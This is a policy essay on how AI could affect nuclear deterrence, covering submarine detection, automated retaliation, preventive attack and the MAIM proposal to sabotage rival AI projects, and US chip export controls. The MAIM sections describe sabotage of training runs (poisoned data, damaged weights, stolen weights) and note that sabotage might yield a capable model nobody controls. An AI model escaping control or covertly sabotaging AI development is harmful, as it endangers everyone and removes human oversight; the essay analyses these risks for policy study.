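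Missile defence has less than thirty minutes to detect, track and hit objects that travel at twenty times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys much more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors.

### Deception by AI

All these estimates assume that better sensors and better analysis favour the side doing the searching. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has disputed this for years. Geist and Blumenthal wrote in *Military Deception* (2019) that AI was supposed to give commanders a complete view of the battlefield but that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Geist's later book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what he calls fog-of-war machines. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) explains that these deception systems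 combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and false radar returns. She reports that Geist thinks total awareness is out of reach because reasoning under uncertainty has limits.

The Modern War Institute reaches a similar conclusion and gives examples of such deception. Underwater drones could copy the sound of a missile submarine, so that an enemy hunting a dozen submarines hears hundreds. Hackers could insert false pictures into a satellite feed. In Ukraine, both armies already use many decoys that imitate the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. The institute thinks AI could help the hider as much as the finder, and that any lead may be brief and hard to measure.

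This argument is strong because the attacker must be right about every target at the same moment, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to escape. Alignment doesn't remove the attacker's problem. An aligned system would have to tell its president that it had doubts, because it can reason only from the data it has, and the enemy may have planted some of that data. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike to resolve those doubts.

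According to the catalogue summary of *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist thinks AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. Governments that can't tell what is real may arm faster and spy more aggressively, but that uncertainty may also make them hesitate to attack.

### The case that a large lead changes the answer

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive. He expects that if AI does most of the design, paperwork and engineering, military hardware will cost the country that leads in AI about a tenth as much by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate missiles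 with small warheads might also reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which he fears would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

His argument depends on how much it costs to build a weapon compared with how much it costs to defeat it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so defence is hopeless. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, which reverses the ratio. But that is a hundredfold drop, and he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold drop would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could still make defence more expensive by adding decoys.

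Even a tenfold drop in costs may be too much to expect. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on production. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for free, costs would still be between a third and a half of today's. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects some of that fall, because the price of a part often pays mainly for its design and testing. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

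Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree with Pimpale that speed matters. If one country's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt their forces, those forces will be vulnerable for a time. Large construction projects would give rivals some warning, since no state can launch large numbers of satellites in secret, but better software for analyzing intelligence a state already collects would give none. Such software is the greater worry with aligned AI, because a state could use an obedient system to search years of stored satellite images the day the system was ready.

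### How many warheads have to survive

A simple calculation shows why disarming a nuclear state is so hard and how it might become possible. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. On average ten survive, and the chance that the attacker destroys all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

If each warhead's chance of reaching its target falls to 0.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker could achieve this reduction without becoming ten times better at finding submarines. If 5 per cent of the warheads survive the attack and missile defences stop nine in ten of those, each warhead has a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching its target. Pimpale's argument deserves attention despite the weak arithmetic on costs, because the effects of moderate success in several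 areas multiply.

Even so, a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one city would deter nearly any leader in peacetime, though perhaps not one who believed the enemy was about to launch anyway. To have a 99 per cent chance of losing no cities, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of getting through to about 1 in 20,000.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each warhead survives independently of the others, but warheads on one submarine survive or are destroyed together. The table keeps the total at 200 warheads and varies only how they are grouped into sets that survive or are destroyed together.

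| How the 200 warheads are placed | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| Each survives independently, with a 5% chance | 99.996% |
| Ten submarines with 20 warheads each, each submarine with a 5% chance | 40% |
| One submarine with all 200, with a 5% chance | 5% |

The average number of survivors is ten in every row, so a government that looked only at the average would miss the danger. Some weaknesses affect the whole arsenal at once. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has found a way to block every launch order, retaliation can't be more than 90 per cent certain. Having different kinds of weapon with separate communications would help, but buying another 2,000 warheads wouldn't.

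The parts of a real arsenal are less independent than they look. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that in peacetime most of a country's weapons sit at known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, with only a handful of submarines hidden at sea. AI could add another shared weakness. If a state ran its early warning, submarines and missile trucks with copies of the same aligned model, a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest.

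The calculation also can't determine how much damage is enough to deter, which Winter-Levy describes as a long-running dispute. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that assumption is right, AI could matter well before it made a perfect strike possible, because a president who expected to lose fewer cities might take more risks in a crisis.

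### Machines that retaliate by themselves

An enemy that can't destroy all the weapons might hope to kill the people who could order their use. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to counter that threat. According to Horowitz, most accounts agree that the system notified the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and, if no reply came, passed the authority to launch to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Winter-Levy describes it as triggering retaliation automatically, but in Horowitz's account people still carried out the launch.

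Interest in such systems persists. The Modern War Institute says Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear-armed underwater craft. North Korea announced in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. Some American analysts want an AI-enabled dead hand for the United States.

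Automating retaliation is attractive because it makes the threat more believable. A surviving official might decide that killing millions of foreigners after the war was lost would serve no purpose, and an enemy might gamble on that. A machine that launches automatically removes that decision. But it deters only if the enemy knows that it exists and works, and a government can hardly let foreign inspectors examine it.

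Reliable retaliation also makes a mistake harder to stop. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. A system that acted on its own sensors would have had no officer to question the warning.

An aligned system would not launch out of malice or because it had misunderstood its instructions, but it might still be wrong about whether an attack had happened. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones to learn from, and that an enemy or a third party might feed it false signals. Since attacks are so rare, even a reliable system's alarms could be mostly false. If, purely for illustration, a real attack came once in a thousand years on average and a convincing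 false alarm once in a hundred, ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

A careful aligned system might do better than Perimeter. It could compare satellite, radar, seismic and radio data, and it would take into account that its controller didn't want a war started by a computer fault. It could also wait until the facts were clear, and a government that trusts it to retaliate later has less reason to launch on the first warning. But each extra check gives the enemy another way to delay the response, perhaps by faking signs of normal life in a capital it has just destroyed. The builders must decide how much evidence the system needs before it retaliates, and requiring less makes the threat more certain but an accidental war more likely.

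Horowitz expects most governments to avoid full automation, because leaders dislike limiting their own options and armed forces want weapons that act only on orders. He thinks states are more likely to risk automation if they fear an attack could disarm them, while those with secure forces can leave the decision to people. If he is right, one country's lead in AI could frighten a weaker nuclear state into automating, which everyone would regret.

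### Who would still be protected

The threat of nuclear retaliation should continue to deter two rivals with similar AI, provided both keep adapting their forces. AI would help each side hide its own weapons as well as find the other's. This contest would be expensive, and faster trucks, wider authority to launch and quieter radios would raise the risk of an accident.

If one controller has a sole lead, its nuclear rivals are still protected as long as they can repair weaknesses in their arsenals faster than the leader finds them. That protection could fail without warning if the leader discovered a weakness common to a rival's whole arsenal. Countries without nuclear weapons are in a worse position because they would depend on an ally's promise to risk its own cities for theirs. If the leader was their only such ally, they would have no one to protect them from it.

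If AI spread widely, the threat of retaliation would still deter states but would do little against a group with no territory to strike. More countries would also be able to search for their rivals' nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute gives the example of South Korea, which already has plans to attack North Korea's missiles with conventional weapons and might use AI to find them. North Korea might then prepare its forces to launch more quickly, even if South Korea intended to strike only in self-defence.

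In all three cases, AI cannot replace a second-strike force unless it produces another weapon that can survive an attack and reliably retaliate.

The first signs of trouble would probably be changes in how governments handle their nuclear weapons. They might build more warheads, let junior commanders launch them, or plan to fire on warning instead of waiting for an explosion. A state could do all this years before anyone's AI could find a submarine, because it would only have to believe that its rival was close to being able to. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are already racing to add AI to nuclear command and control, and warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave people less time to judge the information they receive.

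## Preventive attack and sabotage against a rival's lead

Threats of retaliation do not stop a rival from gradually growing stronger. A government that fears the result might use force or sabotage while it still can. Strategists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches when it thinks the enemy is about to strike.

Several governments considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes after 1945, and a few carried them out. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make preventive attack a standing threat against any state that tried to dominate the others through AI.

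### Why a stronger rival can't promise restraint

War makes little sense for rational governments, because it destroys things they could have divided. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength.

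Suppose two states divide something worth 1 unit in each of ten periods. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war now and no chance from the second period onwards. Whoever wins takes everything for all ten periods, and the war costs each side 0.15 a period. For the declining state, fighting now is worth:

10 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.15 = 3.5

To keep the peace, the rising state can give the declining state all of this period's unit. It can also promise a share of later units, but from the second period on, the declining state has no way to punish a broken promise. The declining state can therefore count on at most 1 from peace, so it attacks, which gives it 3.5.

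The war is worth 3.5 units to each side, less than the 5 each would get from an even split of the ten units. The rising state would agree to that split today, but it would have no reason to keep to it once it grew stronger. The war can therefore happen even if neither side hates the other or makes a mistake.

The result depends heavily on the losses from war. If fighting causes losses of 0.6 a period, as a nuclear war might, attacking is worth 5 − 6 = −1, which is worse for the declining state than giving up everything. The break-even loss is 0.4 a period. Second-strike forces raise the losses well above that, so a nuclear state can decline without being tempted to attack, and a rising one can be fairly sure of surviving its rise.

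According to Powell (2006), the same basic mechanism underlies pre-emptive attacks and disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power. AI chips are an example, because a state that gives them up this year will bargain from a weaker position next year.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

In 1945 the United States had a nuclear monopoly that it was bound to lose, and some Americans wanted to use that advantage against the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a staunch pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell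 often framed this as an ultimatum, under which Moscow would face war if it refused international control of the bomb. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned him.

The United States did not start a preventive war partly because it could not be sure of winning. Its few bombs would have killed great numbers of people without stopping the Soviet army, which could have overrun Western Europe. Officials who expected a long monopoly also saw no need to hurry. In April 1950, NSC-68, a major policy review, rejected preventive war as unacceptable to most Americans and unlikely to force a Soviet surrender. Because the moral and military arguments were both against war, we can't tell from this episode whether scruples alone would have held back a government certain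 of victory.

The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years because the Soviet Union had capable physicists, spent whatever the project needed and stole the design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, passed on the details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. The theft probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The United States could not use its bombs to catch Fuchs, or to slow a Soviet laboratory without going to war.

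### Attacks on nuclear programmes, from Osirak to Iran

Later governments did attack nuclear programmes, though only in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, with many more staff, and stopped only after the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the American government seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, a computer worm found in 2010, broke centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium.

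In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days, and the United States joined in. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant and agreed to an inspection, but cancelled it when the Israeli attacks began, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

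The bombing stopped work at the sites it hit. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair them since June 2025 (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*). It is much less clear what happened to the uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and a bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) think Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

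In November 2026, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had returned to Iran only once, for a four-day visit to a power station in September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Tehran refuses to let inspections resume until the American military threat ends.

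The first campaign did not settle the matter, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. The war that followed was still going on in November, with at least 8,000 dead by The New Arab's count. President Trump said the war was necessary to stop an Iranian bomb, but NDTV points out that Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, had written that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants. Trump's Secretary of State gave other reasons for the war, so fear of a bomb may not explain all of it. But leaders order preventive attacks based on what they believe about a rival, and they may not believe good intelligence.

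The attackers in Iran destroyed large, fixed plants but lost track of a small, portable stockpile of 440 kilograms of uranium. An attacker would face the same problem with AI, because data centres are large and fixed, while model weights are portable and much easier to hide than the uranium. The United States and China, the most likely rivals in AI, could also respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran couldn't do.

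### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would not try to build superintelligence.

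The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works at a hundred times human speed, copied ten thousand times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of responses, each more severe than the one before:

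1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what they are training and where.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the work. They might alter training data, damage the weights or make chips fail more often. Stealing the weights also belongs here, since it narrows the gap between the two states.
3. Hackers openly disable cooling systems or nearby power plants, or delete code.
4. Missiles strike the data centres or the power plants that supply them. The three think this would probably be unnecessary.
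5. The attacker threatens other things that its rival values, or widens the conflict.

They think the attacker has the advantage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could interfere throughout construction. Spying is even easier, and they say a single unpublished flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most AI companies.

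On their own, such threats could easily start the war they are meant to prevent, so the proposal includes measures to reduce that risk. Governments would tell one another which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go. They would build large data centres away from cities, keep chips out of the hands of reckless regimes, and develop more ways to disable a project by cyberattack so that nobody had to use missiles. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences and so stay vulnerable to each other. Inspections would help to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and an AI inspector might report only whether a site was complying, without revealing its secrets. Eventually the powers might share an off-switch.

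Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage because training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But then it doesn't work as a warning, because a government that blames its own engineers for the failed run will start again. The reverse mistake is worse, because a government whose run failed by accident may blame its rival and retaliate.

### Three objections and the replies

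Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make the most detailed case against the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They object first that nobody can say what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none large enough to justify a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion is a clear enough trigger, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without ever defining how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

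The power grid is a weak precedent, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while the share of research done by machines can rise gradually from a tenth to nine-tenths with no clear date on which the process became recursive. The same American threat also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite its 2018 version to argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American project by cyberattack. If the threat deters attacks on the grid, it presumably also helps deter attacks on the power plant beside a data centre, which is a target on the third rung of the ladder.

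The second objection is that a developer could spread its training across many sites, hide or bury them, or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and too hot to bury easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that defending against all these dangers would slow a project down. This is a good answer while training is under way. After that, hidden copies of the weights would survive the loss of the data centre, so sabotage would have to come before training ends.

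Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND warned in March 2025 that the need to act early would be dangerous. A state with poor intelligence might attack too soon, and one that was losing the race might willingly sacrifice its smaller AI industry to ruin its rival's larger one. They also doubted that the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a state would lose its programme whether it gave in or was attacked.

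Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race creates the temptation to strike early, and that this temptation would exist even without MAIM. Russia, for instance, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed warnings and inspections make a hasty attack less likely. Sabotage would at least force a rival that won't stop to spend money on protection, and might steer it towards safer methods.

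Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the temptation to attack early. But they also want governments to treat a bid for AI dominance as something like an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. Governments that accepted this would find it easier to justify an early attack, whether or not anyone had arranged the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, a campaign that looked short and finished when they wrote in September 2025.

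### What alignment changes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on states fearing both loss of control over AI and domination by a rival. Aligned AI removes only the first fear. Because the leader and its rivals share that fear, removing it leaves them without a common reason to want inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Alignment removes that risk and gives the winner a system that does whatever it is told, which makes winning the race both safer and more valuable. Rivals could then no longer justify sabotaging the project as protecting humanity, only as protecting themselves.

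The leader could promise to use its AI peacefully, but this is the promise that the rising state in the example could not make. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that it would not reassure Russia. A system that acts only with both powers' consent, which a joint project could build, might solve this problem.

Sabotage could also undermine the assumption that AI is aligned. A hacker who corrupts a rival's training data to weaken its model might instead produce a capable model that nobody controls. A cautious saboteur would therefore attack the power supply rather than the data, although that would be harder to hide.

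### Detecting that a rival has crossed the line

The United States detected the 1949 Soviet bomb test from air samples it collected without Soviet cooperation. But the samples came too late for prevention, because the Soviet Union already knew how to make the bomb.

MAIM depends on rivals getting a warning before the threshold is crossed, but AI may give no unmistakable sign even afterwards. Satellite images can show a data centre and help analysts estimate its electricity use, and customs records may reveal chip purchases. This evidence shows the size of a project but not its purpose, since the same building could be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The developer might also keep its best system secret. A spy inside the company could learn more, but a government can hardly show its allies a stolen message as proof, and the company may have planted it.

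The amount of warning is also in dispute. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks a recursion could be over within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. A government can plan and carry out sabotage in months. If it had only days, it could only set off something it had already hidden in the rival's systems, so it would have to begin the sabotage long before anyone knew whether it was justified.

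*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on what this uncertainty implies for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger because it makes developers neglect safety and security. Alignment would weaken Brundage's argument about accidents, though companies in a hurry would still guard their model weights badly. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and a government that thinks it is winning has little reason to be open.

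RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty could make pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

### Whether an AI lead would outlast the nuclear one

The reasons for attacking a leader depend on how long its lead will last. Wildeford and Delaney expect a short one. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and they think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. James Fearon adds in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions before it can win a battle. That work would give a rival time to catch up.

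Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If AI research sped up tenfold, a state six months ahead would make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before its rival reached the same starting point. The leader could also use its system to guard its weights and sabotage the rival. This is the best reason to expect a longer monopoly than the U.S. nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, because aligned AI can help protect a lead in ways that a stock of bombs could not. The strength of this reason depends on whether research would really speed up that much, and on whether the rival could get the weights before the leader fixed its security gaps.

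A short lead is not necessarily safer. In the earlier example, suppose the rising state's advantage lasts three periods, after which the two states are level and split each unit evenly. The weaker state can then expect 1 unit now, nothing for three periods and half a unit in each of the last six, for a total of 4, which is more than the 3.5 it would get from fighting.

The leader now has a reason to attack. At the start of its advantage, with nine periods left, it is certain to win a war, which would be worth 9 − 1.35 = 7.65 to it. Letting the other side catch up is worth only 3 + 3 = 6. The weaker state can foresee the attack and may decide to fight first after all. If war lowers the payoff by 0.6 a period, however, attacking is worth only 3.6, so the leader leaves its rival alone.

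In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. Most discussion of MAIM concerns attacks on the leader, but a state with the only aligned superintelligence might be the more likely attacker.

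### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, think preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and also believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop its decline. Leaders might come to expect such a shift from AI, but it is harder to believe that attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be cost-effective.

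*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which Burdette wrote with Mueller and two others, looks more broadly at six routes to war, including preventive attack and new opportunities for aggression. RAND sums up its advice as not to lose sleep over them. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller gives the core of the argument, which is that AI would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new motive for one and deterrence then failed. He adds that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, believing that China would make better use of it.

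Fearon goes further in the same volume, arguing that if AI doesn't end a country's vulnerability to nuclear attack, coming first in the race gives no sudden military advantage that would justify panic or a preventive strike. He also distrusts arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. In his view, anyone who accepted them would have to destroy all work on such AI everywhere, including in their own country, since nobody could safely hold that kind of power.

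The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 theory and reaches the opposite conclusion to Burdette's. It argues that the risk of war is significant as one state nears superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. The disagreement is largely about how much a war would harm the states fighting it. Someone who thinks superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival will expect the leader to suffer less in a war and the stakes to be enormous for everyone else. Anyone who expects second-strike forces to survive will side with Burdette, whose view is more likely to be right for now because disarming a nuclear state is difficult.

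The remaining option is sabotage, which takes far fewer resources than war. Mueller points out that if an attack takes almost no resources, a state has little reason not to try it, even when it will probably fail. The threat of retaliation does little to deter sabotage because an attacker may expect to stay hidden.

Other RAND researchers want to make a rival's lead less frightening instead of threatening to destroy it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend investing in resilience, inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand the arrival of a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to attack beforehand, but nobody knows what it would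 have to withstand.

Between two nuclear-armed rivals, a preventive missile attack is still too dangerous for the attacker. Spying and covert sabotage could still delay a project by months, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might become more stable if both sides accepted inspections and agreed on what to look for. If one state is alone in the lead, it would mostly be the one threatening others, and a country without nuclear weapons that tried to catch up could face attack or sabotage, as Iran has. If many states have capable models, an attacker could still wreck a small country's data centre but would have little hope of destroying every copy of the weights.

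MAIM would probably begin to fail when governments started burying data centres, scattering their chips and refusing visits. A state might do this only to protect itself, but its rivals would see less and have more reason to attack soon. Iran had agreed to open its plant at Isfahan to inspectors before the bombing, and seventeen months later they were still waiting to get in.

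## Stopping the spread of the technology

Nonproliferation means keeping a technology from spreading to more actors. Bombing a nuclear programme is a last resort, and governments have more often tried to keep the ingredients of a bomb away from other states, which is cheaper and less likely to start a war. The closest counterpart to nonproliferation in AI is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China.

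### Why withholding fissile material worked

Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly, but the material did not. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. To raise that share, a state needs an enrichment plant to separate two almost identical forms of the metal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes this difficult and expensive step as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which a state must extract once the fuel is spent.

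The IAEA counts this material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran held before the 2025 attacks, enriched to 60 per cent, contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. That is between ten and eleven significant quantities, which fits the estimate of up to ten bombs.

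Some critics think these thresholds are much too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 kilograms of uranium-235. But the agency would have to make that correction only once, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The current uranium figure dates from the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025).

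Making fissile material takes years and leaves traces that inspectors can find. Each additional bomb needs more of it, and a state that gives some away has less for itself.

In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and American intelligence thought ten more countries might follow. Exporting states drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, according to Asterisk. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

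The suppliers were only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build, but according to Asterisk, a careful and patient cheater would probably still succeed. Pressure and protection from the superpowers also held some states back, and most governments decided against the bomb. A similar policy for AI would need an ingredient that suppliers could withhold, and it would work much better if most states didn't want the technology.

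### Chips

Chips are the best candidate for that ingredient. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A handful of governments could therefore cut off most of the world's supply.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report every resale, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building safeguards into the chips themselves, which is impossible with uranium. A chip could work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks, and shut down if it was in a forbidden country. It could also need regular electronic permission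 to keep running.

Unlike plutonium, chips can be reused after they train a model, so a smuggled shipment stays useful for years. An embargo also leaves the buyer with the chips it already has, so the embargo's effect grows slowly, as those chips wear out and newer ones elsewhere outperform them.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting the chips they could not buy. Demand fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres offered computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably also took some chips into China.

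A US Commerce Department rule restricting the rental of advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo.

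The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the US government thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted to China. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and it had backed a bill to give it authority over such sales, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

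Washington still lets Chinese companies buy some chips directly under licence. The best of these is the H200, two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips. Under the terms of January 2026, shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what goes to American customers, and an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Beijing has been reluctant to let them in. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for its permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

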